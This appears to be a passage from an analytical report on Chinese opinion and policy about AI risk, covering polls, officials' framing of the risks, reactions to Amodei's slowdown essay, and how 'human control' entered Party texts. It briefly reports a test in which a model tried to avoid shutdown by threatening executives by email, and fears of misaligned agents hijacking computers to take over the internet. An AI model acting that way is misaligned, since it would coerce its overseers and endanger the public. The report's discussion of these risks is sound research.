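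Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious, from 18 to 20 April 2024. They recruited respondents through Treehole (树洞), online forums that are open only to each university's current students, and paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan through WeChat.

| Question or statement | Yes or agree | Neutral or unsure | No or disagree |
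|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 14% | 61% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% |

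The 17% is much lower than Zeng and Sun's 68%, but Zeng and Sun asked about the risk from strong AI, which a person can think dangerous without expecting anyone to build it. Only half of the students expected AI to overtake people at all. Corvino and Li misread the earlier survey. They report that around 90% of its respondents expected strong AI only after 2120, but 89% is the share who expected it at any date, and the most common answer was 2050.

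Students put misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked it last in response to a nearly identical poll question, so the low ranking isn't unique to China. The ranking also depends on which risks are listed. When Corvino and Li asked which of AI's own risks was most concerning, existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy, which got 27%. When lower preferences were also counted, misinformation ranked above existential risk.

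Corvino and Li conclude that elite Chinese students worry less about the existential threat than people in the West do, but their evidence is mixed. In an American YouGov poll, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. The students answered a question about how worried they were, so the two results aren't directly comparable. One question, about worry over AI's effects on one's own life, had the same wording in both countries. In the United States 72% worried little or not at all, compared with 49% of the Chinese students. The students were therefore more worried on that measure, although a sample of students isn't a fair match for a sample of adults.

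The statement about cooperation was phrased negatively, so disagreeing with it could mean different things. The 60.7% of students who disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation probably include many who think cooperation is essential, but they may also include some who think AI will be unsafe whatever the two governments do. The figure is therefore the most support the survey can show for the belief that cooperation would make AI safe.

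### National polls

Researchers at Tsinghua surveyed a wider sample of 2,000 mainland adults online in July and September 2025 for the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). They set quotas for age, gender, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents rated how threatening 17 security challenges were to China. "Uncontrolled" general AI and super AI becoming a reality ranked 13th, with an average of 2.86 out of 5.

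About 30% of respondents rated the threat of runaway AI high or very high, 31% medium and 38% low or very low. Most therefore didn't see it as a serious threat, though about 60% saw it as at least a medium one. Runaway AI scored higher than nuclear war (2.66), which the students had considered a likelier cause of extinction. Both results can hold, because people can think nuclear war is unlikely and still believe it is the event most likely to kill everyone if it happened.

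Respondents worried more about the use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields (3.05) and about a foreign technological blockade of China (3.28). They worried most about competition with the United States (3.60).

The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) shows why a low score for AI risk may have little to do with AI. In November 2025 its pollsters questioned about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries about 32 risks, including "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence", and scored each risk from 0 to 100. The top risk in China was the United States, with a score of 38, while the top risk in the United States was political polarisation, with 67. Because Chinese respondents gave every risk a low score, comparing the two countries' AI scores directly would be misleading. The index also includes a question about how prepared the country is, so people who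 trust their government to cope automatically report a smaller risk.

The most striking evidence of Chinese optimism about AI comes from commercial polls, but they mostly ask about products. Ipsos, a market research company, asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2022, 78% of its Chinese respondents agreed, the highest share of any country polled, compared with 35% of Americans. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), agreement in China had risen nine points by spring 2025. In a larger survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 69% of respondents in China said the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

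Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of Chinese respondents are excited about AI, but 79% say they use AI tools without always trusting them, the highest share in any Asia-Pacific market polled. Enthusiasm for a shopping assistant also isn't strong evidence of how people feel about superintelligence. Zeng and Sun's respondents welcomed a technology they thought could threaten human existence. A poll by the British firm Public First would allow a better comparison, because it asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included AI development. But Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* doesn't list China among the countries.

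### Who answers, and how freely?

All the Chinese polls here that give their method were conducted online. In developing economies, online respondents tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the general population. Quotas can correct for age or region but can't add people who never go online. Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries in the KPMG survey remain after researchers control for age and education, so sampling alone probably doesn't explain a 34-point gap.

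Political caution is harder to measure. The Munich pollsters warn readers to treat their Chinese results carefully because people in autocracies may not feel free to answer honestly. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, which may have made them doubt that the survey was anonymous. They also strongly supported government regulation, as the government would want. But large majorities of Americans favour regulating AI too, and students who were afraid to displease the state would have been unlikely to name surveillance as their leading worry.

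Political caution probably doesn't explain why few students fear extinction. In April 2024 the leadership had not yet said much about loss of control, so neither answer was clearly the safe one. By 2025 official documents were warning about it, which gave cautious respondents more reason to call it a serious threat, but most people in the Tsinghua poll still didn't.

### Why the optimism?

The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) offers several explanations. The simplest is that Chinese people find AI useful. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have put AI assistants into the apps people already use for maps and shopping. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy in Shanghai, thinks dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. But about half of internet users in both China and the United States think AI might take their jobs, according to S&P Global's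 *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026).

Another explanation is the experience of economic growth. The technology writer Afra Wang describes a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has an online shopping addiction. To someone with that history, AI looks like the next in a long series of improvements. *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, points to earlier history, when science and technology helped rescue China from foreign aggression and internal collapse.

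People may also trust the state to manage the risk. Some parents told the Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government wouldn't permit anything harmful. Another possibility is that people hear fewer warnings. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement, and China doesn't allow independent trade unions, which are among AI's loudest critics in the West. According to Lawfare, Chinese citizens can voice concerns online but cannot turn them into independent pressure on policy. *Mandate of AI*, an essay in Wang's newsletter, argues that the industry defines the future in Silicon Valley, while the state does in China. If so, Chinese company founders have less opportunity to frighten the public with their own predictions.

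#### What the data can separate

Economic growth may explain why people are excited about AI, but it doesn't explain why relatively few people in China are nervous about it. India has also grown quickly, yet Ipsos found that people in India and Thailand were about as positive as people in China but much more nervous. In India, 79% were excited and 63% were nervous.

Indonesia resembled China in the 2025 Ipsos data, with very high excitement about AI and fewer than half of respondents nervous. Indonesia is not subject to Chinese censorship, and it is mostly Muslim, so the claim that Confucian and Daoist culture keeps people calm doesn't fit it well. But 76% of Indonesians trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, while the United States had the lowest share of any country surveyed, at 31%. This suggests that trust in the state explains the calm better than censorship or culture does,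 though one similar country is weak evidence.

ChinAI discusses an older finding that is also consistent with trust in the state. Only 17% of Chinese respondents supported private companies using facial recognition, compared with 30% of Americans, so Chinese people don't welcome every new technology. The students' worry about surveillance is less consistent with that trust, since the Chinese state does so much surveillance. People can also want the government to regulate AI without believing that it will do so competently.

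The effect of a smaller debate is nearly impossible to see in these polls, because someone who has heard the warnings and rejected them gives the same answer as someone who has never heard them. ChinAI doubts sweeping claims about Chinese enthusiasm for AI partly because 20% of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" to a question about AI in a 2019 global poll. In the 2025 Tsinghua poll, fewer than 5% were unsure about uncontrolled AI, but that was a different question, and people can give a rating without having thought about the subject.

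Media tone is the one explanation that researchers can test directly, as the Tsinghua team did. It gave some groups of respondents news reports about US-China trade, then asked everyone to rate the United States out of 100. People who read no reports gave it 41, those who read negative ones gave it 35, and those who read positive ones gave it 48. Tone was not the only thing that mattered, since neutral reports raised the rating most, to 50.

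This shows that a few articles can shift opinion, at least briefly, but the subject was America, not AI. The finding also can't explain the gap between the two countries unless Chinese coverage of AI is much more positive than American coverage, and the older comparisons found that both were upbeat. The same design would work for AI. One group could read 南风窗's account of the attack on Hugging Face, another could read about hospital chatbots, and both could then answer Zeng and Sun's questions.

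## Why are the warnings recast as questions of growth and national power?

Respondents in the 2025 Tsinghua poll worried less about runaway AI than about competition with the United States and a foreign blockade of technology. Many Chinese economists, policy advisers and officials have similar priorities. Some respond to Western warnings by saying that China would be in more danger without AI than with it, and that the harms to worry about are lost jobs and wasted money. Others ask who gains power if the world accepts an American company's account of the risk.

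### The fear of falling behind

The economic reply to the warnings draws on Chinese history. openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* connects Chinese attitudes to AI with the Century of Humiliation, the Chinese name for the period from the 1840s to the 1940s when foreign powers repeatedly defeated and exploited the country. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, once spoke of selling China chips to get its programmers "addicted" to American technology, which recalled the Opium Wars. Lin Longnian had appealed to the same history at the Shanghai debate in 2017.

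The argument is that a country that stops developing AI will fall behind, and a backward country can't defend itself or make its people richer. Other countries won't stop, so stopping alone would weaken China without making anyone much safer. The point about other countries is a good one, and American politicians rely on it too. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI would lose the US its edge over China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes often hearing the safety argument that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. Each country can therefore give the other as its reason for continuing to develop AI.

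But this doesn't show that falling behind is the greater danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being overtaken would do a country 10 units of harm and losing control of AI would do it 1,000. If slowing down raises the chance of being overtaken by 50 percentage points, its expected harm is 5 units. Racing is then worse if it raises the chance of losing control by more than half a percentage point. People who still prefer to race must think their own country's restraint would reduce that chance by less than this. They may find loss of control far-fetched, or they may think someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. An agreement between countries would address only the second reason.

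### Immortals and craftsmen

Some Chinese writers also think Americans have misunderstood what AI is for. Di Dongsheng (翟东升, 2025) makes this case most vividly in *China's AI Strategy*. Di is a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing and often exchanges views with officials, including those at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency.

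Di says Americans pursue AI as Daoists once pursued immortality. They expect a general model to reach sudden enlightenment, the "singularity", after which it will match or surpass the best experts in every field and keep improving itself. They hope to beat China by reaching that point first, and they fear that China will reach it before them. Chinese AI, in his account, is more like an experienced craftsman who keeps getting better at particular trades. It is used in mines, ports, hospitals and hotels, and earns money from customers.

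This approach is called "AI plus", which is also the name of the government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy. Di's example is MegaRobo, a company whose automated laboratories run experiments around the clock. In a café at its factory, two robotic arms can make a thousand drinks a day, and the human "manager" only restocks the supplies.

Di's account of the singularity is a recognisable version of the intelligence explosion, but he treats it as a faith. He thinks AI may keep approaching the singularity without reaching it. He expects speculation in AI to peak during the 2026–2030 plan and then collapse, and advises investors to move into gold, silver and Chinese currency. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He wrote that most well-known AI companies had little prospect of profiting from AI, and that some firms had found it less efficient than human programmers. A year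 later, Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters in a row, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and AI was writing most of the new code at Anthropic and MiniMax.

Di's forecast about work is also hard to reconcile with his doubts about the singularity. He says that when cars replaced carriages, many more drivers replaced the coachmen. He expects AI to destroy far more jobs than it creates, because robots will even make and maintain the robots. He predicts that employment will become a privilege and that a degree in any subject will lose most of its value. But machines that can do nearly all the work of scientists, engineers and factory workers would be very close to the all-round expert that he mocks Americans for expecting.

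Di predicts that humanity will divide into people who control AI and people whom AI controls. He asks whether a country's institutions can keep the two groups from growing further apart, which is a serious question about inequality. But he assumes that some people will control AI, whereas in Bostrom's argument even its owners lose control.

The two countries also differ less than Di suggests. He admits that some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, have followed the Americans into general-purpose AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal and that other Chinese laboratories talk to investors about recursive self-improvement. Chorzempa called himself an outlier, but Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, also reported in June that Chinese developers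 were trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, introducing the translation of Di's essay, describes Xi Jinping's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems as "no less messianic" than the American pursuit of superintelligence.

### Bad debts and rice bowls

Other Chinese experts worry more about what AI costs than about what it might do. Fu (2025) collected their doubts in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. A common complaint is that every province wants an AI industry, whether or not it has any use for one. The Party secretary of Guangxi, a region of little importance to Chinese AI, said Guangxi could not be absent from the field. Tan Tieniu, who had earlier said it was up to people whether AI became an angel or a demon, warned that copying the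 same projects everywhere would leave overcapacity and bad debts. Xi asked in July 2025 whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

Several experts also thought the technology was overrated. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people generalised from isolated successes and promised too much. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the internet regulator, said in April 2025 that large models were still far from being real tools of production. Baidu's Robin Li argued in 2023 that building one foundation model after another wasted enormous social resources, and that developers should rely on a few existing models. Baidu already had its own model, so Li stood to gain if others took his advice.

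Economists raised a different objection. Wu Xiaoying of Peking University compared AI to the Solow paradox, named after the American economist who said in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Tencent's research institute argued that investment, not higher productivity, accounted for much of the economic growth linked to AI. These objections may still hold as models improve, because companies can be slow to reorganise around a new tool. Sun's remark has held up less well, at least for programming.

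Fu also counts Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi among the sceptics. Yao had described a test in which a model tried to avoid shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives. But Yao and Zeng fear that AI will become too capable, while Mei and Sun complained that it wasn't capable enough. A government could act on both complaints by spending less on AI, but to regulate AI it would have to decide which to believe.

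#### How jobs moved up the list

*China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a survey from early 2024 in which Sheehan asked influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks by how much they worried about each over the coming decade. Employment came sixth. When he repeated the survey in early 2026, employment came second, almost level with misinformation. Catastrophic risk, another option, must have finished well behind both. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific because each had only about a dozen participants. The second survey also took place before the OpenAI break-out in July.

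Several policy insiders separately told Sheehan that a dispute over driverless taxis had changed official thinking. In June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter accusing technology companies of snatching drivers' rice bowls. A couple of weeks later one of Baidu's driverless taxis hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the subject became one of the most discussed on Chinese social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking driverless taxis and cancelling at the last minute, but he could find no record of this.

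Official texts began to reflect the worry the following year. The "AI plus" plan called for assessments of how AI applications would affect employment. A national standard with instructions for them soon followed, though companies don't yet have to carry them out. An arbitrator in Beijing ruled that an employer could not dismiss a worker just because AI could now do the job. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see rulings like this as a way to slow the change and gain time. They are less likely to pay generous benefits to people who lose their jobs, because Xi has warned that welfare breeds idleness.

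Officials also worry about public anxiety over AI. The *Science and Technology Daily* wrote in a headline that AI must be controllable and that "technological anxiety" must be controllable too. Russell would apply the word "controllable" to machines, but the headline also applies it to the public.

The Wuhan taxi dispute suggests why jobs got attention and extinction didn't. It involved identifiable people with a grievance, and the Party watches closely for organised protest. Nobody there had a comparable grievance about superintelligence. This explains why officials noticed the risk to jobs first, but it doesn't show which risk is larger. The two risks are also connected. An AI that can replace AI researchers can build its own successor, so mass unemployment among programmers and recursive self-improvement might arrive together.

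The priority on growth may not be permanent. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that policy has moved in cycles between growth and control since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders think its technology and economy are. After ChatGPT came out, for example, the leadership wanted to catch up, so it put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy, and the internet regulator greatly weakened its draft rules on generative AI. If this pattern holds, Chinese leaders may become more interested in control as their companies close the gap.

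### The power to define a risk

The other reply to the warnings is about power between countries. Chinese officials and scholars speak of discourse power (话语权, huàyǔquán), the ability to set the terms in which people discuss an international question. Guan Jianbin had a similar worry when he objected to Trump's new name for AI. Dong Ting's *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) applies the idea to AI risk. The essay first appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy republished it.

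Dong begins with Geoffrey Hinton's warning at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. Scientists and policymakers from China, the United States and Europe seemed to take the warning seriously, but fierce competition resumed as soon as the panels ended. Dong asks why humanity can't unite even to survive, if the threat really is existential.

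Dong argues that the warnings are recast this way because countries compete to define the risk. Experts can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon and the warming of the climate, but nobody can prove to everyone whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something unknown. The side that gets its definition accepted as scientific consensus can therefore influence which technologies people develop, which companies gain and what the rules say.

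Americans talk about "existential risks" from "frontier models", and Dong points out that this presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits their experience in regulating data. OpenAI and Anthropic each stress the kind of safety research they are good at. Dong also describes China's slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" as a narrative, one that challenges Western dominance. Dong says a risk can be "constructed" in this sense and still be real, so technical research and safeguards remain essential.

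This argument is fairer than most official comment, but it doesn't solve the puzzle. By Dong's own account, climate change has measurable indicators and an increasingly solid scientific consensus, yet countries have struggled to cooperate on that too. Countries can agree about a danger and still compete if each gains by leaving prevention to the others. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Huxiu described among AI companies, and it would remain even if every country adopted the same definition.

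Dong's remedy also depends on the size of the risk. Dong wants "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules and learn from one another, instead of one global agreement. That is a sensible way to regulate chatbots or driverless cars, because a country whose rules fail will mostly harm itself and can change the rules. But if one country's rules allowed an irreversible loss of control, nobody could learn from the mistake.

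### Slow down, but stay ahead

A year after Dong's essay, Amodei, an American executive, gave Chinese critics a much better example than any of Dong's when he called for slower AI development in an essay of 12 September. OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already said in June and July 2026 that safety might require slower development. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found some coverage of these earlier statements in mainstream Chinese media but no official response. Amodei's essay drew an official response within days.

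In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up development of the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents showed in July what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, without halting progress.

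His plan has three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic has already committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can verify compliance.

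Amodei also wants the United States not to sell China powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. He thinks American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. If chip controls stretched a one-year lead to two, the companies could spend up to two years on extra safety work, instead of one, before a Chinese company overtook them. Amodei therefore sees the controls as a way to gain time for safety, but from Beijing it looks as though they would hold China back to give American companies that time.

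The Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's essay. It also quoted his hope that the measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". The article could present the measures as a matter of national power without a hostile interpretation, because the quotation explicitly makes widening America's lead a goal.

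#### The official response

When a reporter asked about the debate on 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper sound global governance of AI. He called for open and inclusive development but took no position on whether companies should slow down. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay proof that Washington wanted technological hegemony. This remark probably comes from a statement about distillation that the *Global Times* dates to a few days before Amodei published the essay.

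The experts the *Global Times* interviewed focused on motives. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms industry commentator, found it contradictory for Amodei to say a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models and faces growing competition from cheaper Chinese ones that anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology supposedly decides the fate of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and keeps rivals out. But Liu added that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

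Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought that American politicians who opposed a slowdown and executives who wanted one shared the aim of containing China. The industry analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted only the others to do so.

If both calling for a slowdown and refusing one count as containment, no American policy on the speed of AI could be evidence against this argument. The argument also conflicts with an article the same newspaper had published on 14 September. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026) quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who worried that Washington's fear of being overtaken was pushing safety and long-term risks aside. Chen added that even the winner of a race could not escape the risks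 of AI. Anyone who believes this has a reason to welcome some kind of slowdown.

Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei talks about China, and only lightly touched on the idea of pacing. They say that if someone combines a technical proposal with an attack on the Party, the Party will answer the attack. The silence in June and July supports them, because the earlier appeals hadn't drawn the same response. But the comparison is imperfect, because by mid-September Coxon's resignation had made the subject much more prominent, and Xi and Trump were about to meet.

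### What supports the suspicion

Chinese critics could find the link between AI safety and American power in Anthropic's own statements. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told a US Senate committee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important controllable factor that could let the Communist Party close the gap in AI. He also said that AI companies had a responsibility to put America's national security first, and that Anthropic was the only frontier company that refused to serve majority Chinese-owned firms, wherever they operated. In a paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Party to catch up. The company asked for tighter export controls again in July 2026 (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

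Anthropic also has military ties. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A Chinese official who read that would find it hard to see Anthropic as a neutral safety organisation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing a race to China to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, and questions whose interests the talk of rivalry has served since then.

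Other facts don't fit a coordinated plan of containment. Trump dismissed Amodei's idea on 14 September, the day Guo complained of fear-mongering. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). His administration had also loosened some controls on advanced chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, calling that decision "nuts". Sullivan and a co-author had argued that chip policy should depend largely on whether superintelligence is close. So Americans disagreed about both parts of Amodei's proposal, and their government had moved away from both.

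There is strong evidence that Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead of China, since the company says so openly. The evidence that its call for a slowdown is only a pretext is much weaker. Anthropic asked for chip controls long before it asked for slower development, so it didn't need a slowdown as an excuse. Amodei also says that pausing made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

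### Does the motive matter?

American critics are also suspicious of Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm from AI more likely, and that nothing about the technology's future is inevitable. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. He doesn't think Amodei should be the one to decide the pace.

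Someone's motives matter when we have only their word for a claim. Suppose a company would warn of disaster nine times out of ten if its models were dangerous, and just as often if they were harmless, because warnings attract investors. We would then learn nothing from its warning. If it would warn only three times out of ten when the models were harmless, the warning should triple the odds that they are dangerous. Liu's point about incentives is a good reason to think that the true rate for harmless models is closer to nine in ten than we might have hoped.

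The suspicion that Anthropic's warnings serve its commercial interests doesn't apply to evidence that others can examine. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack happened at Anthropic's main competitor. Some people who warn of loss of control have no stake in Anthropic's success. Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their colleagues described a catastrophic intelligence explosion in 2021, before Anthropic had sold anything. Yao wasn't trying to protect an American company's market when he spoke in Shanghai in 2024.

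The motive is more relevant to the remedy. Someone can accept that AI may escape control, and even that companies should slow down, without accepting that the United States must stay ahead while they do it. Amodei needs a separate argument for that, and Anthropic gains if people believe it. Bauschard writes in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. A lead would give the United States more time to work on the alignment problem, but it would still have to solve it.

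Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but that he isn't convinced superintelligence would give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. He said nuclear security specialists find it hard to believe that a rival's AI could simply disable a country's weapons.

Judging arguments by the motives behind them would count against some Chinese advocates of cooperation too. The *Global Times* presents China's free models as an opportunity for the whole world. Di wants China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt its AI, even at a loss, in what he calls a "land-grabbing" spirit. American warnings can be true even if the people giving them want to profit, just as Chinese models can be useful even if China offers them to gain influence.

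Ma's prediction that no company would slow down is easier to check, and it has not held up well. By late November, both Altman and Amodei had said that their companies had slowed internal development, and Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Sceptics may want proof, which Amodei's embedded evaluators are supposed to provide. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, lists both the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily and his proposals for legislation.

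### Sceptics outside the ministries

Official comment was harsher than much of what other Chinese people wrote. Sheehan and Zhuang describe a lot of the technology and business media coverage as fairly factual, with articles that tracked the positions of American executives. Many critics doubted Amodei's motives, while others doubted that a slowdown could work. Sheehan and Zhuang think this reaction resembles the American one, and call it scepticism rather than rejection.

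Sheehan and Zhuang also report that some influential people in Chinese AI policy are increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response, though the wider technical and policy community is not embracing the idea. These people spoke privately and remain anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many there are or how much power they have. But they had little to gain by contradicting the official line, except perhaps the goodwill of an American researcher.

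### "Development is paramount"

The fullest public response from senior Chinese experts came on 2 December 2026 at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong, organised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Xinhua reported the speeches about trust and shared benefits, including a remark by the chairman of the host university's council that the question had changed from what AI can do to what it should do. Its report didn't mention the dispute about slowing down.

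The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the dispute, and *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarised its report. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quoted him at greater length, saying that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gao wanted regulators to focus on making AI trustworthy.

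Headlines called this a rejection of the American appeals, and Gao did oppose a general slowdown. But he would restrict systems that might exceed what their designers intended or change their own goals unaided. In the 2021 paper, he and his colleagues had warned that a self-improving system would lead to catastrophe by default. His exception covers much the same danger, so he seems to have kept that worry.

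Gao's position is therefore closer to Amodei's than either man's supporters might expect. In his November essay, Amodei proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the Hong Kong panel spent much of its time on the same subject. The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with it. But Amodei would slow all frontier development until safety work catches up, while Gao would let everything continue except the dangerous systems.

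Gao's approach requires regulators to recognise those systems in time. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, said that the companies that build leading models may not know beforehand when one will cross the limits set for it. If Xue is right, a rule that covers only models that can rewrite their own goals might not be applied until a model has already done so. The early-warning yellow lines in Shanghai AI Lab's framework are one possible answer, but no company has to use them.

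Chinese authorities already slow AI down over some concerns. The Beijing ruling on dismissals delays the replacement of workers, and a chatbot has to pass tests for political content before it can go on sale. Gao's principle therefore can't rule out every delay, and the disagreement is about whether loss of control is serious enough to justify one.

Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on China's AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. Evidence is a reasonable standard, but Amodei blames market forces for the race. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside constant innovation. That comparison favours delay, because a new aircraft model can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. Under the same standard, AI companies would have to release their models much more slowly.

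Neither the economic reply nor the one about power settles what Chinese companies should do about their own self-improving systems. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself, and removing every chip control wouldn't make that model any safer. Chorzempa thinks Chinese laboratories expect to use the alignment solutions that American laboratories develop. If so, they would benefit from an American slowdown that produced more safety research, if the Americans shared it. But those solutions won't help a company that builds self-improving AI before anyone has found them.

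Gong's most practical suggestion was mandatory reporting of AI incidents. He also wanted Beijing and Washington to agree on what counts as an accident and which accidents to report to each other. These reports would give people outside the companies some of the evidence they now lack, but only about past failures that the companies noticed.

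## How did loss of control enter Party and government texts?

Gao Wen, who told the Hong Kong forum in 2026 that development is paramount, lectured on AI in October 2018 to the Politburo, the two dozen or so people who lead the Communist Party. As of August 2024, according to Sheehan, he was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. At the 2018 session, Xi Jinping asked for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable", which then mostly meant controllable by China. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival. The wording changed in small steps, in texts of very different authority.

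### From "controllable" to "under human control"

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the national AI plan in July 2017, so ministries and provinces had to act on it. The plan calls for "safe, reliable and controllable" development. The problems it lists are changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. Officials were to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on ethics in the long term. Loss of control isn't on the list. Singer and Sheehan suggest this is because Chinese leaders then thought of AI as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, which nobody expects to escape human control.

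The first hint came in September 2021, in the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence", produced by a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan. One of the six norms includes a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The document is soft law, offering guidance without penalties, and one ministry's committee doesn't speak for the leadership.

Two years later, in October 2023, Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that includes a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Chinese officials can safely repeat anything Xi has endorsed, so his endorsement gave the phrase much more authority. But the initiative mainly addresses other governments and gives Chinese companies nothing specific to do.

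A few weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain. Sheehan points out that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had often worried about being shut out of international rule-making. China could have signed because it feared AI or because it wanted a say in international rules.

"Human control" also has a narrower military meaning. Concordia AI reported that a government white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, calls for keeping weapon systems under human control, a position that doesn't require any view on superintelligence.

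### Beside food and drugs

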